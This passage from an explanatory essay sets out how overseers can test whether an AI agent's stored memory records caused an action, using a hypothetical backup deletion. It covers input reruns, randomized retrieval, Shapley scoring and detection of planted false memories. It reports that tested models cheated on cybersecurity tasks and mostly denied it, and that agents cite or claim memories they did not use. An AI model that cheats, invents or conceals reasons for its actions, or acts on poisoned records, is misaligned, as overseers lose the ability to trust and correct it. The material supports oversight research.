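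Zhao and colleagues measured success rates, which can hide changes in how an agent reached its goal. Some of their tasks also needed no stored experience. On one set of 100 questions, the agent got 62 right with its records intact and 63 to 65 right after each of seven kinds of damage to them, presumably because the model's training had already covered enough. Training can't cover Dana's approval, but an agent that deletes old backups by default would delete them even without a record of it.

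### Changing the record and running the agent again

The strongest test changes the record and keeps everything else in the input the same. The overseer takes the saved input from just before the deletion and connects the agent to a copy of the server, so that it can't delete anything real. The same input can lead to different outputs, so the overseer has to run each version many times. Here are some invented results:

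| Change to the input | Runs out of 100 in which the agent deletes the backups |
|---|---|
| None: the entry says that Dana approved deleting the old backups | 90 |
| The overseer removes the entry | 60 |
| The entry says that Dana refused | 5 |
| The entry says that Dana approved some new office chairs | 61 |
| The approval stays, but the overseer changes an unrelated entry | 89 |

Without the entry, the agent deletes the backups in 60 runs, so at most 60 of the 90 deletions with the entry would have happened anyway. At least 30 happened only because of the entry. There is therefore at least a one in three chance that the agent would have left the backups alone on 5 March if it hadn't seen the approval. The test can't settle whether it would have done so in that one run. It does show that the agent often deletes backups with no approval at all, which is a separate fault.

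The result for a refusal shows that the agent responds to what the entry says. On its own, though, it would greatly overstate the importance of the approval, because it compares approval with refusal, when the question is what the agent would have done without the approval.

The last two rows are controls that check whether the effect comes from this entry's content, since any extra text or edit might change the model's behavior. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses similar controls for robots with memory to test whether changing the memory alters the outcome and, separately, whether the effect is specific to facts the task depends on. It also warns that two runs started from the same random seed may not be identical.

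The direction of a change matters too. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is 1020. It counts the model as relying on the hint only if the model's answer changes to the one in the hint. The hints are correct, because a wrong answer copied from a hint would already reveal its source.

An overseer can sometimes tell from a distinctive detail in the record, without rerunning anything. Suppose the approval entry misspells a folder's name, and the agent's first command on 5 March contains the same misspelling. If that misspelling appears nowhere else in the input, the agent very probably took it from the entry.

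To rerun the agent, the overseer needs the saved input and the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn. The overseer should edit the input directly rather than just ask the agent to forget a note, because Mao and colleagues found that agents often keep a claim in their notes after being asked to change it.

### Giving records a random chance to matter

An overseer might instead delete the entry from the store and let the agent search again. Behnam and Wang show why this can mislead. A stored record affects the output only if it reaches the model's input, so for a given question,

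effect of storing the record = P(the search retrieves it) × effect of the record once it is in the input.

If the search never retrieves the record, the product is zero, no matter how much the model would have used it. A zero could therefore mean that the record is useless or that it was never tested. When the researchers added and removed stored records at random, the model's input stayed the same 52% of the time.

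Their method, Causal Memory Policy, changes what the agent retrieves. Suppose the model has room for six records. Ordinary search fills four of the places, and the software fills the other two with records it picks at random from a pool. With 90 questions and a pool of 32 records, there are 180 random places to share out, so each record gets five or six. The estimated effect of a record is then

average score when the software picked it − average score when it didn't.

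The method assumes only that every record has some chance of reaching the input, and the random places guarantee this for every record in the pool. Behnam and Wang then compared the estimated effects of records that the questions required with those of other records. In a pair with one record of each type, the required record should have the higher estimate. It did in 66% of pairs with the new method and 54% with random changes to the store, where guessing would give 50%. The improvement came from records that ordinary search rarely or never found. The two methods did equally well on records that ordinary search found at least 80% of the time.

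The estimates were much better for a single question than for an average over many. On one set of conversations, the figure was 78% for the question at hand and 58% when the researchers pooled the questions. An overseer should therefore test the approval entry on the decision to delete the backups rather than rely on a general score for how useful the entry is.

This method has serious limits. The researchers made sure that the pool contained the required records, and when they tried three practical rules for choosing a pool, the rules found almost none of them. Putting random records into a working agent's prompts can also make its answers worse. The method measures effects on task scores, whereas an overseer wants to explain one action. But an investigator could use the same design on reruns of 5 March, randomly varying which records the agent sees and noting whether it deletes the backups.

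*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) argues that ordinary logs can't replace such experiments. Suppose an agent always retrieves exactly two records and succeeds in 70% of its tasks. Without any records, it might succeed in 50%, which would mean each record adds 10 points, or in 30%, which would mean each adds 20, or still in 70%, which would mean the records add nothing. The log fits all three possibilities equally well, and a longer log of the same kind would too.

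Behnam proves that this holds for any fixed number of records, and finds that standard tests of memory systems didn't determine the value of any individual record in any of 55 set-ups. If an agent always retrieves two records together, an overseer also can't use the log to separate their effects. The remedy is to vary how many records the agent retrieves and to include relevant ones it has seldom used. On one store, this raised the share of records with a measurable value from 0.1% to 80%, while accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

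### Two records that each suffice

Suppose the agent's input on 5 March contained both the approval entry and a rule Priya had saved: "Backups older than 90 days can be deleted without asking." The old backups are all more than 90 days old. Suppose also that the agent deletes backups only if something permits it.

| Records in the input | Does the agent delete the backups? |
|---|---|
| The approval and the rule | Yes |
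| Only the approval | Yes |
| Only the rule | Yes |
| Neither | No |

If the overseer removes either the approval or the rule, the agent still deletes the backups because of the other. A test that removes one record at a time therefore shows no effect from either, although the agent would not have deleted the backups without at least one of them.

A cause can be "operative" in Martin and Deutscher's sense even if its effect would have happened anyway. The removal test is stricter because it requires the approval to have been necessary. If removing one record has no effect, an overseer should therefore remove both, and then put each back on its own.

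The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, turns these results into a score for each record. The score is the difference a record makes when it is added, averaged over every order in which the records could be added. If the approval is added first, it changes the outcome from no deletion to deletion, which counts as 1. If it is added after the rule, it changes nothing, which counts as 0. The approval's score is (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2, and the rule gets the same.

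Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, prove the same result for two harmful records and test how much it matters. They planted false records among an agent's memories of long conversations. One question was how some dogs had reacted to snow. The dogs had been confused, but the researchers had planted one note that they were excited and another that they were thrilled. Either note was enough to make the agent answer wrongly, so deleting only one didn't help.

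In 285 cases like this, removing one record at a time identified 12% of the planted records and corrected the agent's answer 6% of the time. MeClear, which estimates Shapley values, identified 83% and corrected the answer 68% of the time. With only one planted record, the two methods corrected about the same share of answers (87% and 90%). But MeClear identified exactly the right pair in only about half of the 285 cases, so an overseer shouldn't treat the records it flags as a final answer.

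The number of possible combinations doubles with each added record, so five records have 32 and 20 have more than a million. Yang and colleagues therefore used 16 random orders for each set of five records. *MemTrial* (2026), which studies agents that manage investments, uses a classic experimental design that tests only eight of the 16 combinations of four factors. This design can miss effects that depend on three factors at once, but when two records can substitute for each other, the effect depends only on those two.

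The opposite problem arises when records have an effect only in combination. In Behnam and Wang's tests, about 20% of the model's answers were correct until it had every record it needed, when the share rose to 73%. Suppose Dana's approval covers "the folders on Priya's list", and the list is in a separate record. Removing either record prevents the deletion, so testing them one at a time would make each seem responsible for the whole effect.

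A Shapley value describes what records can do across many combinations, but it doesn't identify which one the agent used on 5 March. The order of events may show that. If the log shows that the agent opened the approval, deleted the backups and never opened the rule, then the approval shaped the deletion and the rule didn't. Removing the approval and letting the agent search again could hide this, because the agent may find the rule and delete the backups anyway. The overseer should therefore remove only the approval and keep the rule out of the input, as it was on the day.

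If both records were in the same prompt, the overseer may not be able to tell from reruns which one the model relied on, but can still decide what to fix. If Marco forged the approval but Priya's rule is genuine, the deletion was permitted, and correcting the approval won't change what the agent does next time. If Marco forged both, the overseer has to remove both.

### "I remember that Dana approved"

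An agent that deleted some backups may tell the overseer, "I remember that Dana approved." The agent may have relied on a correct entry in the store when it deleted them. But the model could also have made up the claim because approval is the usual reason for a deletion. Or the agent may have looked up the entry only after the overseer asked about the deletion, in which case the record shaped its answer but not the deletion itself.

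The overseer therefore has to test the answer and the deletion separately. If the entry wasn't in the input when the agent answered, the agent can't have been reporting its contents. If it was, the overseer can change "approved" to "refused" and ask again. If the agent still says Dana approved, it isn't relying on the entry. If the answer changes, the overseer knows it came from the entry, but must rerun the decision to delete the backups to find out whether the entry influenced that too.

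The closest evidence on how often models invent such claims comes from studies of citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that uses what it learned in training to write that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a document to cite. The citation is correct, but the document played no part in the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether the passages a model cited had shaped its answer by copying four words of the answer into a passage it hadn't cited. In one case, the model had correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film, citing an article about Ledger. They added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the television episode, although the article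 about Ledger was still there.

The model moved its citation in this way for 9% to 15% of its claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these did no better overall. All four models are small and the original dates from 2024, so current models may be more likely to cite the sources they actually used. The study also didn't cover what models say they remember. But it shows that a model can cite a real, relevant-looking source it didn't use, so an agent's statement "according to my note of 3 March" doesn't prove that the note influenced what it did.

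An agent may also have a reason to hide what it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

### Stored reasons and stored observations

Suppose the agent saves two notes after deleting the backups. One reads "On 3 March Dana wrote: 'You can delete the old backups'". The other reads "I deleted the backups because Dana had approved". The model wrote both, and either could be wrong. An overseer can check the quotation against the chat archive, but no other system recorded the agent's reason. The backup server's log shows only what the agent deleted and when.

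An explanation written by a later session is even weaker evidence. The model in that session could read the text the earlier session left, but had no access to the computation behind the deletion. It therefore had to infer its explanation from the records, and the overseer could make the same inference with better sources.

An explanation from the same session can be wrong too. Khan and Bhuyan cite an earlier study, VERITAS, which found that two search agents' written reasoning didn't always match their searches, the information they found or their answers. A longer explanation doesn't necessarily reveal more, either. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers several times. Across 32 comparisons, changes in the length of the models' written reasoning didn't correlate significantly with changes in how much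 it revealed to a monitor.

Sometimes there is little reasoning to store. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

A stored reason can still suggest what to test. If the agent says it acted on Dana's approval, the overseer can start by removing that entry from the saved input. A reason the agent wrote in a plan before it acted is more useful, because the plan was then part of the model's input and could have influenced the deletion. The overseer can test the plan like any other record, by editing it and rerunning the agent.

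A false explanation can also cause later actions. Suppose the agent deleted the backups because the disk was full but wrote "I deleted the backups because they were more than 90 days old". It later finds this note, takes it for a rule, and deletes another set of backups.
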